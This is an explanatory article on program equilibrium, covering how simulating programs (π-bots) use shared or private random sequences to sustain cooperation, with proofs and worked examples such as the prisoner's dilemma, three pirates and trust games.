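Changing how Player 1 responds doesn't help. Always taking from the same player after a defection rewards the other for defecting, and choosing at random makes the transfers partly cancel out. If Player 1 always takes from the player whose program it didn't run, the inequalities lead to the same contradiction with a and b exchanged. Player 1 needs to know the order of the defections. Cooper and colleagues' later programs can find this order by simulating both players at several points of the imagined repeated game.

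## Shared randomness: several opponents and long histories

A program that simulates two others can't control the total number of simulations when each run draws its own random numbers. One simulation may stop immediately while the other starts a long, branching chain of further simulations. Cooper and colleagues (AAAI proceedings, April 2025) avoid this by making all the simulations stop at the same point.

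Their method gives each program an endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 as input when it starts, so the program doesn't draw numbers while it runs. Whoever runs a program must supply its sequence, so a simulating program can choose which random numbers the simulated programs get. Cooper and colleagues' programs pass on their own sequence with some numbers removed from the front.

Suppose all the players' programs receive the same sequence. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld imagines a central party that generates it and gives it to everyone. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. This count, T, is the program's time step, which is the number of rounds of an imaginary repeated game it simulates before it acts. A program at time step 0 acts without simulating anything.

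The policy changes too. In the original π-bot it replied to a single action by one opponent. In the shared-randomness π-bot it replies to everything that all the players did in every simulated round:

```
Input: all players' programs, the shared sequence, a private sequence
T = how many shared numbers come before the first one below ε
For each round t from 1 to T:
    make a copy of the shared sequence without its first T + 1 − t numbers
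    run every player's program, including this one, on that copy
    record the actions as round t
Return the policy's reply to rounds 1 to T
```

### Four numbers, three simulated rounds

Let ε be 0.1 and let the shared sequence begin 0.7, 0.4, 0.9, 0.05. The first number below 0.1 is the fourth, so T is 3.

| Round | Numbers removed | Sequence the programs receive | Their time step |
|---|---|---|---|
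| 1 | 3 | 0.05, … | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.9, 0.05, … | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.4, 0.9, 0.05, … | 2 |
| Real game | 0 | 0.7, 0.4, 0.9, 0.05, … | 3 |

In round 1 the sequence starts with 0.05, so every program plays its policy's opening move. In round 2 each program is at time step 1 and simulates one round. It removes one number, which leaves 0.05 at the front, so it reproduces round 1 exactly. In round 3 each program simulates two rounds, reproducing rounds 1 and 2. The real game is the fourth round, and every program enters it with the same history of the first three rounds.

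All the simulations end at 0.05, however many a run starts. The number of players therefore no longer affects whether the programs finish, and ε can be as small as the players like. When each run drew its own numbers, a program that ran both of its opponents might never finish if ε was below 1/2.

### Why a program can't tell that it is in a simulation

A program that could recognise simulations would cooperate in them and defect in the real game. Shortening the sequences prevents this. A program in round 3 receives 0.4, 0.9, 0.05 and so on, together with the texts of the players' real programs. The missing 0.7 is the only sign that another round follows, and the program never receives it. The numbers it does receive form an ordinary random sequence, like one it would get in a real game at time step 2.

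The program knows its time step, just as a player in a repeated game knows which round it is, but it doesn't know how many rounds will follow. At every time step, the current round is the real one with probability ε, which is 10% here. In the repeated game, ε is the probability that the current round is the last.

### Strategies with a memory

Grim trigger now works, because the policy receives the whole history. Suppose Row submits grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma, and Column submits a program that defects at time step 1 and otherwise cooperates. With the four numbers above, both cooperate in round 1, Column defects in round 2, and Row defects in round 3. In the real game, the history still contains the defection from round 2, so Row's program defects again and earns 5. A tit-for-tat policy would have cooperated, because it would have responded only to round 3, when Column cooperated.

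A program that always defects against grim trigger earns 5 if the time step is 0 and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 4ε, the same as against the ε-grounded FairBot. The FairBot deters occasional defection as well only if ε is at most 1/3. But grim trigger punishes a single defection in every later round, so two grim triggers are an equilibrium for ε up to 1/2, as in the repeated game.

"Win-stay, lose-shift" works as well. It needs both players' last moves, and these now come from the same round.

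The programs can also solve the three-player game in which Player 1 has to take points from whichever opponent defected first. Player 1's policy is to cooperate until someone defects and then take points from the first defector. Players 2 and 3 cooperate until someone defects and then defect. If Player 2 instead defects from round 2 onwards, Player 3 starts defecting in round 3. Player 1's program has both rounds in its history, so it can identify Player 2 as the first defector and take points from Player 2.

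A Player 2 who always defects gets 11 points at time step 0, when nobody has a history to react to, and 5 points otherwise. This averages 5 + 6ε points, so defecting does no better than the 6 points from cooperating if ε is at most 1/6. At ε = 0.1 the defector averages 5.6 points. Against original π-bots that picked one opponent at random to run, the same defector averaged about 8.2 points.

### Hiding private randomness

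Each program also receives a private sequence of random numbers, independent of everyone else's. A simulator doesn't have its opponents' private numbers, so it has to supply its own, and it gives the same ones to every program it runs. This is a problem because if the simulated programs used those numbers, their random choices would be correlated, whereas the real programs randomise independently.

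Cooper and colleagues deal with this by hiding the action of any simulated program that reads its private random numbers. The simulator records a marker in place of the action. The marker shows which program randomised privately but not what it did. A policy can then punish private randomisation like any other departure from the agreed behaviour.

The marker doesn't spread to programs that merely observe private randomisation. Suppose Player 2's program reads its private numbers in round 2. Player 3's program simulates that round before acting in round 3, finds the marker and punishes Player 2. Player 3's program hasn't used private numbers for its own decision, so other programs that simulate round 3 still see its action. The programs can therefore keep following the history after someone has randomised. Grim trigger could work without this, but policies that eventually forgive need it.

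In the interview, Oesterheld gives an example of why punishment may be necessary. Suppose there are 20 resources, a thief picks one at random to steal, and the others can prevent the theft only by guarding that one. They could simulate the choice if the thief's program used shared random numbers, but not if it used private ones. Their best defence may therefore be to punish the use of private random numbers.

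The rule tests whether a program reads its private numbers. For the game, it matters whether the program's action depends on them, but no algorithm can decide this for every program. By Rice's theorem, the same is true of any question about what programs compute, unless the answer is the same for all programs. Reading is easy to detect, because the simulator can check whether the running program uses the memory that holds the private numbers. Passing the location of the numbers to a further simulation doesn't count as reading them.

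The drawback is an occasional false alarm. A program that reads one private number, ignores it and cooperates gets a marker, although it behaves exactly like CooperateBot. Such programs are therefore an exception to the principle that simulation treats two opponents alike if their outputs are the same.

Private random numbers are still useful for punishment. In some games, holding a player to the minimax payoff requires an unpredictable action, such as a goalkeeper's choice of which way to dive. If the goalkeeper's program used shared numbers to choose, the kicker's program could run it on the same numbers and shoot the other way. The punishers therefore randomise privately, and the markers this produces do no harm because everyone expects them after a deviation.

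### Finishing, and how long it takes

Any group of shared-randomness π-bots finishes with probability 1, even if each uses a different ε, as long as every ε is positive. With probability 1, the shared sequence contains a number below the smallest ε in the group. A program whose sequence starts with the first such number acts without simulating, because the number is also below its own ε. Each simulation starts at least one place closer to that number than the run that called it, and none starts beyond it. If the number is k places from the front of the sequence, the simulations can therefore be nested at most k deep.

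The proof assumes that a program can immediately check whether a number is below ε. A number with infinitely many digits could match ε for arbitrarily many digits, which would delay the check, but this doesn't matter in practice.

Cooper and colleagues also prove that the programs finish if one of them isn't a π-bot, provided that it meets some conditions on how it runs the players' real programs:

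- It doesn't run itself.
- It starts only finitely many simulations directly, and it finishes if they all do.
- It hands on the shared sequence with at most some fixed number *c* of entries removed.
- It doesn't make up special sequences that would have probability 0 of occurring by chance.

A sequence such as 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, ... would break the last condition, and a π-bot with ε = 0.1 would never finish on it. The ban on self-simulation is necessary because the program may pass on the full sequence and could otherwise run itself on the same input forever. The limit *c* prevents the program from skipping every number at which the π-bots would act. Since the program can skip at most *c* numbers at a time, it can't get past *c* + 1 consecutive numbers below ε. With ε = 0.1 and *c* = 2, it takes about 1,110 draws on average to get three such numbers in a row, so a program that skips numbers could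 make the simulations very deep.

These conditions are easy to meet. The cautious program that ran its opponent twice finished only about 1% of the time against the ε-grounded FairBot. A version of this program that passes on the shared sequence finishes with probability 1 against a shared-randomness π-bot. It should remove one number for the first run and two for the second, because two runs on the same numbers would give the same result.

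The programs finish with probability 1, but they can be slow. At time step T, a program starts simulations at every time step below T, and each simulation at time step 1 or above starts more. With n players, this makes (n + 1)ᵀ runs in total, including the original. For three players and the four numbers traced above, computing each player's action takes 4³ = 64 runs. At time step 9, the average for ε = 0.1, it takes 4⁹ = 262,144.

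The expected number of runs is infinite for small ε. With three players, each additional time step multiplies the number of runs by 4 but multiplies the probability of reaching that step by only 1 − ε. If everyone uses the same ε, the expected number is finite only when ε is above 3/4. Cooper and colleagues prove more generally that the expected run time is infinite if at least two players use an ε below 1/2, except for a program that never simulates.

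Nearly all these runs are duplicates, however. Each time step has only n different simulations, one for each player's program, because all the runs at that step receive the same sequence. A program that stores and reuses each result runs only nT simulations. This technique, called memoization, reduces the 64 runs in the traced example to 9 simulations plus the original run. At time step 9, it leaves 27 simulations.

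If results are stored, the expected run time is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε, where ε is the smallest value in use. This assumes that the policies run in polynomial time in the length of the history. For example, if a policy reads through the history once, the expected run time grows at most about as fast as the square of 1/ε.

### The same payoffs as in a repeated game

With shared randomness, the match between programs and repeated games becomes exact. Cooper and colleagues compare the program game with a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round and has two unusual features: all players see the same random number in each round, and a player can hide an action from the others. The random number corresponds to the next number in the shared sequence, and hiding an action corresponds to the marker.

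Their theorem applies when all players but one submit shared-randomness π-bots with the same ε. The remaining player may submit any program, provided that all the programs finish against each other. Each player's expected payoff is then

ε × (expected total payoff in the repeated game).

This is the total payoff divided by the expected number of rounds.

The proof treats the real game as the last round of the repeated game. The total number of rounds, simulated and real, has the same distribution as the number of rounds in the repeated game. All the programs also have the same history, because private numbers can't affect what they record. Play in the first t rounds doesn't depend on how many rounds follow. The programs therefore act in the real game as the corresponding players would in the next round.

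What remains is to compare the last round with the total. Each round that takes place is the last one with probability ε, whatever the players have done. Writing u_t for the expected payoff in round t,

Σ P(round t is the last) · u_t = ε · Σ P(round t takes place) · u_t.

The left side is the expected payoff in the program game, and the sum on the right is the expected total in the repeated game.

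The original π-bots lack this property. Against its counterpart grounded in defection, the FairBot averaged 2.12 at ε = 0.1, rather than the 2.37 its policy earns in the repeated game. The shared-randomness versions of the two programs always agree on the length of the history, so in every game exactly one of them cooperates, and the FairBot's version averages 2.37.

### The folk theorem

Cooper and colleagues use this correspondence to prove a folk theorem. If payoffs are feasible with correlation and give every player strictly more than their minimax payoff, then some program equilibrium of shared-randomness π-bots, all with the same ε, yields exactly those payoffs.

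The proof first constructs an equilibrium of the repeated game.

1. **A fixed schedule.** The players follow a predetermined list of actions, one for each player in each round. A lemma that Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin published in 1991 shows that, for small enough ε, some list gives exactly the target payoffs on average. It also keeps the average payoff from every later round onwards close to the target, so no player ever has too little left to lose.
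2. **Punishment.** If a player departs from the list or randomises privately, all the others hold that player to the minimax payoff in every later round.
3. **Deterrence.** A deviator gains at most some fixed amount G in the round of the deviation. Every later round costs at least some fixed amount δ on average, and the expected number of later rounds is (1 − ε)/ε. Deviating doesn't pay if G is at most δ(1 − ε)/ε, which holds once ε is small enough.
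4. **Translation.** Any program that a player might submit instead corresponds to some strategy in the repeated game and earns the same average. Since no such strategy pays, no such program does either.

The schedule replaces randomisation with something the other programs can check. In the earlier arrangement, which the original π-bots couldn't enforce, Row defects half the time and Column always cooperates. With a schedule, Row defects only in certain rounds, chosen so that their probabilities of being the real game add up to 50%. At ε = 0.1, the real game is round 1 with probability 10%, round 2 with probability 9%, round 3 with probability 8.1% and so on. Column's program can detect a defection in any other round as a deviation.

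Shared numbers also allow outcomes that independent choices can't produce. In the game where two players want to match but disagree about whether *a* or *b* is better, both programs can use the first shared number to choose between them. They then always match and average 1.5 each. No punishment is necessary, since neither player gains by failing to match.

This result covers correlated payoffs, which Tennenholtz's theorem does not, but it leaves out outcomes that give a player exactly their minimax payoff. In those cases, later rounds can't make a deviator worse off, so nothing offsets any gain from deviating. Some of these payoffs are still achieved in equilibrium, such as those from mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

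The closest earlier work to Cooper and colleagues' is by Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, who in 2023 also made simulations of several opponents stop together. Their programs use a shared device that detects how deeply a simulation is nested and gives the same output to all programs at the same depth. The programs can also see the probabilities with which an opponent randomises. One simulation per opponent is then enough, and a program either plays its part in the target outcome or punishes a deviator. Cooper and colleagues' programs see only single actions, which is one reason they need longer histories.

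### Three pirates

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three pirates who have plundered 30 gold pieces. Each can cooperate, defect by trying to run off with more than a fair share, or hire a lawyer.

If all three pirates cooperate, each gets 10 pieces of gold. If some defect and the rest cooperate, the defectors get 14 pieces each, but only the first two in numerical order succeed. Everyone else gets nothing, and the remaining gold falls into the sea. A single lawyer costs his client one piece and is useless against a defector, who leaves the client unable to pay. Two or more lawyers enforce an equal split of 9 pieces each, whatever the third pirate does.

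| Pirate 1 | Pirate 2 | Pirate 3 | Gold pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | 10, 10, 10 |
| Hires a lawyer | Cooperates | Cooperates | 9, 10, 10 |
| Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | 14, 0, 0 |
| Defects | Defects | Defects | 14, 14, 0 |
| Defects | Hires a lawyer | Cooperates | 14, 0, 0 |
| Defects | Hires a lawyer | Hires a lawyer | 9, 9, 9 |

No pirate's minimax payoff is above 9, because the other two can hire lawyers and leave him with 9 whatever he does. For Pirates 1 and 2 it is exactly 9, since defecting always earns them at least that much. For Pirate 3 it is 0, because the other two can both defect. Full cooperation gives each pirate 10 pieces, which is strictly more than his minimax payoff, so by the folk theorem the pirates can sustain it.

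An explicit equilibrium uses the same policy for all three pirates. Each program cooperates if every action in the history is "cooperate", and otherwise it hires a lawyer. Suppose Pirate 1 instead submits a program that defects at time step 2 or later, and the shared sequence is again 0.7, 0.4, 0.9, 0.05. All three cooperate in rounds 1 and 2, and Pirate 1 defects in round 3. In the real game, Pirates 2 and 3 both find this defection in their histories and hire lawyers, so everyone gets 9.

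A deviator can earn up to 14 pieces only if his first deviation comes in the real game, when the others are still cooperating. If it comes in a simulated round, he gets 9. A round is the real game with probability ε, so at ε = 0.1 the first deviation falls in a simulated round nine times as often as in the real game. The pirate gains at most 4 pieces in one case and loses 1 in each of the nine others. In general, deviating doesn't pay if

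4 ≤ (1 − ε)/ε,

which means that ε is at most 1/5. At ε = 0.1, a pirate who always defects averages 9.5 pieces, and the two who cooperate average 8.1.

The punishment works only because both lawyers appear in the same game. If one pirate detected the defection and the other didn't, the single lawyer would achieve nothing and the defector would keep 14. Shared random numbers prevent this, but it can happen when each program uses private randomness, and full cooperation then breaks down.

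### What the players have to agree on

The original π-bots needed very little coordination, since their users could choose different values of ε and draw their random numbers however they liked. Oesterheld accepts in the interview that the new programs give up some of this robustness. In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing programs alone, but the players still have to arrive at compatible programs first.

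The programs can finish, and even cooperate, when the players use different values of ε. If every policy cooperates until someone stops cooperating, each run either starts by cooperating or has a history that contains only cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, two grim triggers with different values of ε still form an equilibrium if neither value is above 1/2. The theorem about payoffs covers this case because it compares a deviator only with the π-bots that the other players submitted, and a two-player game has only one such bot.

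With three or more players, a single large ε can undo the deterrence. Suppose Pirate 2 uses ε = 0.3 and Pirate 3 uses ε = 0.1. Pirate 2's program then cooperates without simulating in 30% of games, and one lawyer can't stop a defector. If Pirate 1 always defects, he gets 14 pieces in those games and 9 in the rest, an average of 10.5, which is more than he gets by cooperating.

Different values of ε can also put the programs in different rounds, which matters if their policies follow a schedule. Suppose two players who want to match agree to alternate between *a* and *b*, but one uses ε = 0.1 and the other uses ε = 0.2. If the sequence begins 0.7, 0.4, 0.15, 0.05, the player with 0.1 is in round 4 and plays *b*, while the other is in round 3 and plays *a*. The players fail to match in about 26% of games. Oesterheld says it is hard even to think of a repeated game in which each player has a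 separate probability of stopping, so the correspondence between programs and repeated games no longer applies.

Filan objects to the ban on private randomness because people might naturally regard their random numbers as their own business. Oesterheld agrees that programs might need to be more tolerant, depending on how much harm private randomising could do in the game. In his example, a program has to choose a password, and if it uses shared random numbers, anyone who simulates it can learn the password. The scheme deals with this by punishing anyone who uses the password to break in, but he can imagine games in which it would be better to let players choose such things privately.

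A shared sequence is harder to arrange than a common ε. Filan points out that the world has many public sources of randomness, and that it isn't obvious which one to use or how to turn it into numbers to compare with ε. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the players could generate the sequence themselves. Each player would include a random sequence in the program they submit, and the programs would add the sequences number by number, keeping only the fractional part of each sum. For example, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 would give 0.5. As long as the others choose uniformly at random, no player can influence the result's distribution.

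A real program can't contain an endless sequence, so each would contain a random string of k bits. The programs would combine these strings and use a pseudorandom generator to expand the result into a longer sequence. This limits the number of possible sequences, so there is a highest possible time step. A program that detected it was at that time step couldn't be in a simulation, so it could safely defect. Cooper and colleagues hope that for large k exploiting this would take too much computation, because a program would have to compute all the possible sequences, and that the gain would shrink as the highest time step rose. They leave the details to future work, including the problem that the strings are part of the programs' texts. A program could therefore work out the full sequence and recognise a shortened one unless the simulator also changed the strings.

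Filan suggested that two unrelated public sequences might not do much damage, provided that both programs eventually stop. Oesterheld first replied that the programs would stop when both sequences gave the signal, but later corrected himself in a note on the transcript. Each program simulates a repeated game in which everyone uses that program's own sequence, and it finishes as usual. The programs' actions in the real game are then independent of each other, just as if the players had only private randomness.

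## Private randomness: deviations that cannot be reliably punished

Players who have no shared sequence can use the private-randomness π-bot of Cooper and colleagues. This program receives one sequence of random numbers, independent of the other players' sequences, and uses it both to set its time step and to supply the numbers for every program it runs. Otherwise it follows the same steps as the shared-randomness version.

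These programs finish under the same conditions as the shared-randomness versions, and storing repeated results keeps the expected run time finite, as it does for those versions. Because a simulated program has no second sequence to read, these programs don't need a marker for private randomisation and avoid the marker's false alarms.

### Histories that don't match

Suppose ε is 0.1. Row's sequence begins 0.7, 0.4, 0.9, 0.05, and Column's begins 0.3, 0.02. Row's program simulates three rounds and acts as if the real game were round 4. It gives both programs Row's numbers in each simulated round, so all the runs stop at 0.05 and the history is consistent. Column's program simulates one round with Column's numbers and acts as if the real game were round 2. Two programs with this ε agree on the round in only about 5% of games.

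In an interview with Oesterheld on the podcast AXRP, Filan suggests that private randomness may be more realistic than shared randomness. With private randomness, a player can sample the others' possible actions but can't find out which ones they will take.

The mismatch causes problems only when a player's action depends on its program's random numbers. In Oesterheld's example, two players want to deter a third, Alice, from deviating. One player's program simulates a history in which Alice deviates and both other players punish her. The other player's program simulates a history in which everyone cooperates. In the real game, the first program punishes Alice and the second cooperates, which happened in neither history. Alice's program uses a third set of random numbers, so it may or may not deviate. Each player therefore detects a deviation independently of whether Alice really deviates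 and of whether the other player detects one.

Filan wondered whether a program might also mistake another player's punishment of Alice for an unprovoked deviation. Oesterheld thinks not, because all the programs in one simulated history use the same numbers, so if one punishes Alice, the history also contains her deviation.

### One random number for every round

Looking back over many rounds does not solve the problem. A player who defects with a small probability in each round will probably defect at least once in a long history, but the player can avoid this by making a single random choice that applies to every round.

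The π-bots shorten their sequences only from the front, and they never remove the first number below ε. The number after it is therefore the same in every simulated round. If Row's sequence continues 0.7, 0.4, 0.9, 0.05, 0.31, every program that Row's program runs can find the 0.31. A deviator's program can look up this number, defect if it is below some threshold q, and otherwise cooperate. In any one history it then defects in every round or in none. (If the players use different values of ε, the program looks for the first number below the smallest of them.)

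Such a program defects in the real game with probability q. An opponent detects a defection with probability (1 − ε)q, because the opponent runs no simulation with probability ε. No other way of defecting with probability q is harder to detect, because the last simulated round alone reveals a defection with probability (1 − ε)q.

In the prisoner's dilemma, private randomness removes grim trigger's advantage over the ε-grounded FairBot. With shared random numbers, two grim triggers were an equilibrium for ε up to 1/2. With private ones, if a player defects with probability q, grim trigger defects with probability (1 − ε)q, just as the FairBot does, so the limit on ε falls to 1/3.

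### The three pirates

With shared random numbers, the three pirates could sustain full cooperation, which gave each of them 10 gold pieces. A pirate who defected alone got 14, but the other two could deter this by both hiring lawyers in response, which left everyone with 9. Cooper and colleagues show that π-bots with private randomness can't sustain full cooperation, whatever their policies.

Suppose Pirate 1 uses the trick just described and defects with probability 3/4. To give the others the best chance of detecting this, let ε be so small that each of them detects a defection with probability almost exactly 3/4. Pirate 1 actually defecting, Pirate 2 detecting a defection and Pirate 3 detecting one are three independent events.

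If the others punish with lawyers:

- Both detect a defection with probability 9/16. They both hire lawyers, and Pirate 1 gets 9.
- Otherwise at most one lawyer appears, which has no effect on Pirate 1. He gets 14 if he defects and 10 if he cooperates, or 13 on average.

His overall average is 9 × 9/16 + 13 × 7/16 = 10.75.

If the others punish by defecting:

- Pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4 and gets 14 whatever the others do, because he comes first in numerical order.
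- He cooperates with probability 1/4. He then gets 10 if neither of the others has detected a defection, which has probability 1/16, and nothing otherwise.

Pirate 1's average is 14 × 3/4 + 10 × 1/4 × 1/16, or about 10.66. Either way, he does better than the 10 he gets by cooperating.

Choosing at random between the two punishments doesn't help. Lawyers work only if both other pirates hire them, while one defector harms Pirate 1 as much as two do, so a mixture still gives him at least a weighted average of 10.75 and 10.66. A larger ε doesn't help either, because it makes detection less likely. At ε = 0.1, he averages about 11.18 against lawyers and 10.76 against defection.

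The choice of 3/4 matters, because each punishment deters some values of q. For very small ε, Pirate 1 averages 10 + 4q − q² − 4q³ against lawyers and 14q + 10(1 − q)³ against defection:

| Probability of defecting (q) | Others hire lawyers | Others defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.5 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| 0.75 | 10.75 | 10.66 |
| 0.9 | 9.87 | 12.61 |
| 1 | 9.00 | 14.00 |

Lawyers deter Pirate 1 only if q is above about 0.88, because two pirates rarely detect a rare defection at the same time. Defecting deters him only if q is below about 0.69, because it hurts him only in games where he cooperates. Between these values, neither punishment deters him.

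Pirate 1 also needs to use the same random number in every round. Suppose he instead draws a new number each round, still defecting with probability 3/4, and the others hire lawyers after any defection. At ε = 0.1, each of the others finds a defection in about 87% of games, and Pirate 1 averages 9.97, slightly less than he gets by cooperating.

### Which payoffs remain possible

Cooper and colleagues extend the argument to any game. A deviating player chooses a probability q of deviating and a strategy to play when doing so. Each of the other players, independently, keeps to the agreed strategy with probability 1 − q and punishes with probability q. An outcome can be an equilibrium only if, for each player, the others have punishments that make every deviation of this kind unprofitable. In symbols, each player's payoff must satisfy

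v_i ≥ min over S′ of max over q and s′_i of u_i((1 − q)s_i + q s′_i, (1 − q)s_j + q S′_j(s′_i) for every j ≠ i).

The symbols have these meanings:

- v_i is player i's payoff in the target outcome, and u_i is player i's average payoff from the strategies in the brackets, with all players randomising independently.
- s_i and s_j are the strategies of players i and j in the target outcome.
- q is the probability that player i deviates, and s′_i is the strategy that player i then uses.
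- S′ is the set of punishment rules, one for each other player. Player j's rule, S′_j, gives a reply, possibly random, to each action that player i might take.
- S′_j(s′_i) is the resulting mix of player j's actions when player i's action comes from s′_i.

The payoffs must also be feasible without correlation, because the real programs act independently.

The proof uses the same trick as Pirate 1. The deviator's program reads the number that follows the first number below ε. If that number is below q, the program uses it to choose an action from s′_i and plays that action in every round. Otherwise it runs the program that the player was supposed to submit. The other programs can respond to the action they find, but they find it independently of one another.

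A slightly stronger condition guarantees an equilibrium. For some positive number λ, every deviation must cost player i at least λq:

v_i ≥ min over S′ of max over q and s′_i of [u_i(…) + λq],

where the dots stand for the same strategies as before. (The published formula has −λq, but its proof needs a plus sign.)

In the equilibrium, each player follows a fixed schedule of actions, as in the folk theorem for shared numbers, and the others respond to the first deviation they detect. The margin λq allows for two small errors. The schedule's later rounds match the target frequencies only approximately, and the other players detect a deviation slightly less often than it happens. Both errors shrink as ε does.

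In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects with probability q against opponents of this kind gets 3 − q − q² when ε is very small. Deviating lowers the player's payoff by at least q, so λ can be 1 and mutual cooperation remains possible.

The earlier arrangement in which Row tosses a fair coin and Column always cooperates meets the necessary condition but not the sufficient one. If Column instead defects with probability q, and Row always defects on detecting this, Column averages 1.5 − q²/2, compared with 1.5 for cooperating. Deviating therefore never raises Column's average payoff, so the necessary condition holds. The sufficient condition fails because, for any positive λ, the loss of q²/2 is less than λq when q is small enough. Neither result shows whether programs of this kind can sustain the arrangement.

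### Rare deviations and a trust game

Oesterheld says on AXRP that deviations with a low probability are usually the hardest to punish. They also lead to a simpler test. When q is very small, two of the independent events almost never happen in the same game. Player i's gain is therefore roughly q times the sum of two parts: the gain from deviating while nobody punishes, and the losses from each other player punishing alone. If the sum is positive even with the harshest punishments, a rare deviation pays. The outcome is therefore impossible if some s′_i gives

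[u_i(s′_i, s_−i) − v_i] + Σ over j ≠ i of min over s′_j of [u_i(s′_j, s_−j) − v_i] > 0.

Here s_−i means that everyone except player i keeps to the target strategy, and s_−j means the same for everyone except player j.

A trust game shows how the test works. Player 1 has $3 and either keeps it or sends it to Player 2. If sent, the money doubles to $6, and Player 2 either returns $4 or keeps it all.

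| | Player 2 is greedy | Player 2 is fair |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Player 1 sends** | 0, 6 | 4, 2 |

Both players prefer the exchange, in which Player 1 sends money and Player 2 returns some, to no exchange. But Player 2 can gain 6 − 2 = 4 by being greedy, and Player 1's only punishment, keeping the money, lowers Player 2's payoff by only 2. The sum of these two changes is 4 − 2 = 2, which is positive, so private-randomness π-bots can't sustain the exchange.

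The payoffs confirm this. If Player 2 is greedy with probability q, Player 1 keeps the money with a probability of at most q, so Player 2 averages at least

(1 − q)(2 + 4q) = 2 + 2q − 4q².

At q = 1/4, this is $2.25. As ε approaches 0, Player 1's average payoff approaches $3, the same as from always keeping the money.

Shared numbers would prevent this. Except for its first greedy action, Player 2's program would then be greedy in the real game only when it was also greedy in the history that Player 1's program had seen. Player 2 would gain $4 if the first greedy action came in the real game and lose $2 if it came earlier, which deters greed for ε up to 1/3. Without shared numbers, a different kind of program can still sustain the exchange by running Player 2's program twice.

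The test detects only deviations that benefit the deviator when they are rare, so it doesn't rule out full cooperation among the pirates. Pirate 1 gains 4 by defecting alone, but he loses 10 if either of the others defects while he cooperates. The sum is 4 − 10 − 10 = −16. He benefits from deviating only because he defects often enough to get 14 in most games.

### Punishing greed only in the wrong rounds

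Private-randomness π-bots can still sustain some outcomes that the original π-bots can't, even with two players. The next trust game is the same as the last one except that a greedy Player 2 returns $2 and keeps $4.

| | Player 2 is greedy | Player 2 is fair |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Player 1 sends** | 2, 4 | 4, 2 |

Suppose the players want Player 1 always to send the money and Player 2 to be greedy about half the time, so that each averages about $3. An original π-bot can't enforce this because it can't tell from one simulated action whether greed is permitted or a deviation. It couldn't enforce Row's coin toss for the same reason.

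Cooper and colleagues solve this with a schedule. Player 2 is fair in odd-numbered rounds and greedy in even-numbered ones. Player 1 keeps the money only if the last simulated round was odd and Player 2 was greedy in it. At ε = 0.1, Player 2 is fair in about 53% of games, and Player 1 averages about $3.05 and Player 2 about $2.95.

Player 1 has no reason to change programs. Player 1 would gain by keeping the money whenever Player 2 is greedy, but can't tell which games those are because the two programs use unrelated random numbers to count rounds. Sending the money earns $3.05 on average, compared with $3 for keeping it.

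Player 2 gains $2 by being greedy in an odd round when the money arrives. But Player 1's program finds that greedy action 90% as often as Player 2's program plays it in the real game, and each time it does, Player 2 loses $2.95 on average. The expected loss is therefore about $2.65, which is more than the gain. A Player 2 who is always greedy averages only about $2.11. With these policies, the programs form an equilibrium for ε up to about 0.29.

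Allowing some greed makes the arrangement easier to enforce. If Player 2 were supposed to be fair every time, being greedy would still gain $2, but losing the exchange would cost only $2. Because Player 1's program sometimes acts without simulating Player 2's, Player 2 would then profit from occasional greed for every positive ε.

### Games in which the players' effects add up

The pirates' cooperation fails because two lawyers have to appear in the same game. In some games, the effect of each player's action doesn't depend on what the others do, so punishments needn't coincide. Such games have additively separable payoffs, meaning that each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on one player's action:

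u_i(a₁, …, a_n) = u_i1(a₁) + … + u_in(a_n).

Here u_ij(a_j) is what player j's action contributes to player i's payoff. The prisoner's dilemma has this form if each player either takes 1 point or gives the other player 3, so that a lone defector gets 4. The version used for most examples so far doesn't have this form, because defecting gains a player 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

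For additively separable games, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem without shared randomness. If payoffs are feasible without correlation and give every player strictly more than their minimax payoff, private-randomness π-bots with a common ε can sustain them in equilibrium. Correlation can't produce any additional average payoffs in these games, so the first condition excludes nothing.

The proof builds on the result for shared randomness. A program acts only on the sequence it receives, so the probabilities of its actions are the same whether or not the other programs receive that sequence too. Switching from shared to private numbers changes how often the players' actions occur together, but not how often each player takes each action. Each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on only one player's action, so its average stays the same. It still equals ε times the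 expected total in the repeated game, so the equilibria of that game carry over.

The game in which Player 1 can transfer points between Players 2 and 3 is additively separable, so the theorem applies. The policies are the same as with shared random numbers. Player 1's program can still identify the first defector because the history it simulates is internally consistent, even though the other programs simulate different histories.

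Suppose Player 2 defects with probability q, which gains 5q points on average. Player 1's and Player 3's programs each find a defection with a probability of at least (1 − ε)q, and each costs Player 2 3 points when it does. Player 2's average net gain is therefore at most

5q − (3 + 3)(1 − ε)q = (6ε − 1)q.

This is zero or negative when ε is at most 1/6. The same calculation applies to Player 3, and Player 1 cannot gain by deviating, so the programs form an equilibrium for these values of ε.

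The limit is the same as with shared numbers, but the punishments are distributed differently. At ε = 0.1, a Player 2 who always defects receives both punishments in 81% of games, one in 18% and neither in 1%, earning 5, 8 and 11 points respectively. The average is 5.6 points, as it was with shared numbers, where Player 2 received either both punishments or neither.

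## The limits of all programs that only simulate

π-bots with private randomness can't sustain full cooperation among the three pirates, or the exchange in the trust game where a greedy Player 2 keeps all $6. Another program might deter deviations that a π-bot can't, by running its opponents more often or on other inputs. Cooper and colleagues therefore ask what any program can achieve without shared randomness if it uses its opponents' code only by running it.

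### Which programs count

A program is called simulationist if it uses the submitted programs' code only by running it, and if every program it gives them as input is either a submitted program or itself simulationist. It may supply any random numbers, and it may run itself.

The definition is recursive, starting from programs such as DefectBot, which is simulationist because it never uses its opponent's code. A program that runs its opponent against DefectBot is therefore simulationist too, and so is a program that runs its opponent against that program. The π-bots qualify because they run the submitted programs only on one another. CliqueBot does not qualify, because it reads its opponent's code as text. A simulationist program may run CliqueBot if an opponent has submitted it, but it may not contain its own copy to test opponents against.

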